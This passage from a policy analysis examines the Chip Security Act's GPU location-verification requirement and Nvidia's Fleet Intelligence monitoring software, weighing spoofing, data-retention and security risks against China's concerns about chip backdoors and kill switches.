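"Untested" is largely fair for location checks on GPUs whose owner wants the check to fail. "New" is less fair, since researchers were locating computers by signal delay 20 years ago. "Potentially infeasible" seems wrong for the committee's text, which allows audits and requires only feasible techniques. It would better describe a law that required proof of every chip's position to within a few miles, even when a determined state was trying to fake it.

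The Townhall piece also makes a commercial argument. In 1998 Congress put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. The author, who voted for that law, fears the same result for chips. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

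The satellite case shows that export rules can drive customers away. The Huawei figures are weak evidence that location checks would do the same, because Huawei made those sales in China, where US controls already limited what Nvidia could sell. Evidence from Malaysia or the Gulf states, where customers can choose between American chips with monitoring and Chinese chips without it, would be more relevant. A light software requirement also burdens customers much less than the satellite rules did, although some may object to being monitored at all.

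### Spoofing and new vulnerabilities

Critics also worry that operators could fake their location. Hoefer's objection about proxies applies to the location data described in Fleet Intelligence's public documentation, because a proxy changes the internet address and the operator writes the zone label. The objection fails against a timed answer signed by the GPU. Nvidia hasn't released enough detail to show whether it applies to the company's actual method.

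Monitoring could also make data centres less secure, because Fleet Intelligence adds a program with an outside connection to every enrolled server. Nvidia has sensibly limited this risk. By default, the agent accepts local requests only through a file that the server's administrator controls, and under the installation guide, operators install new versions themselves. An attacker who broke into Nvidia's cloud service would therefore have no obvious way to push malicious software to the servers.

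The more serious risk seems to be theft of data from the cloud service. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* for an early version gives a default retention period of 365 days, so a thief could obtain a year of usage figures for many companies at once. A system that only had to check location would need far less data. Customers can turn off metrics, and a regulator concerned only with smuggling could let them do so without losing anything it needed.

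### The dispute over backdoors

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged risks from backdoors (hidden ways to access or control a device) in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. When it announced its monitoring service later that year, it repeated that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, backdoors or kill switches (ways to disable a device remotely).

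The denial of tracking is consistent with Fleet Intelligence because the denial is about hardware. The agent is separate software on the host, and a GPU works without it. However, customers who object to tracking may not care much about the difference, particularly now that some customers have to install the software.

The public code supports Nvidia's position on kill switches, at least for the agent, which reads data and has no function for stopping a GPU. The operator can also remove the agent, so it would be a poor way to disable a chip against the owner's wishes. An effective off-switch would need something like Petrie's licensing scheme, in which the chip itself stops when its permission runs out.

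Backdoors are harder to rule out. The agent's source code is public, but much of the GPU's firmware is proprietary. A GPU would still pass attestation if firmware approved by Nvidia contained a backdoor. China's regulator therefore can't use Fleet Intelligence to confirm Nvidia's denial, though the software doesn't provide evidence of a backdoor either. An independent audit of the firmware would be more convincing to both sides.

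The Chip Security Act could meet its main goal without a kill switch. The provision that Rehman quotes would require a way to verify whether chips have been diverted, which could be done by having chips report their location or by having inspectors check that they are in the right racks. But the Act's definition of a security mechanism is broad enough to include one that also disables chips. Whether the Commerce Department could demand such a mechanism will depend on the Act's final wording. An explicit ban on kill switches in the law would address part of China's objection without weakening the location requirement.
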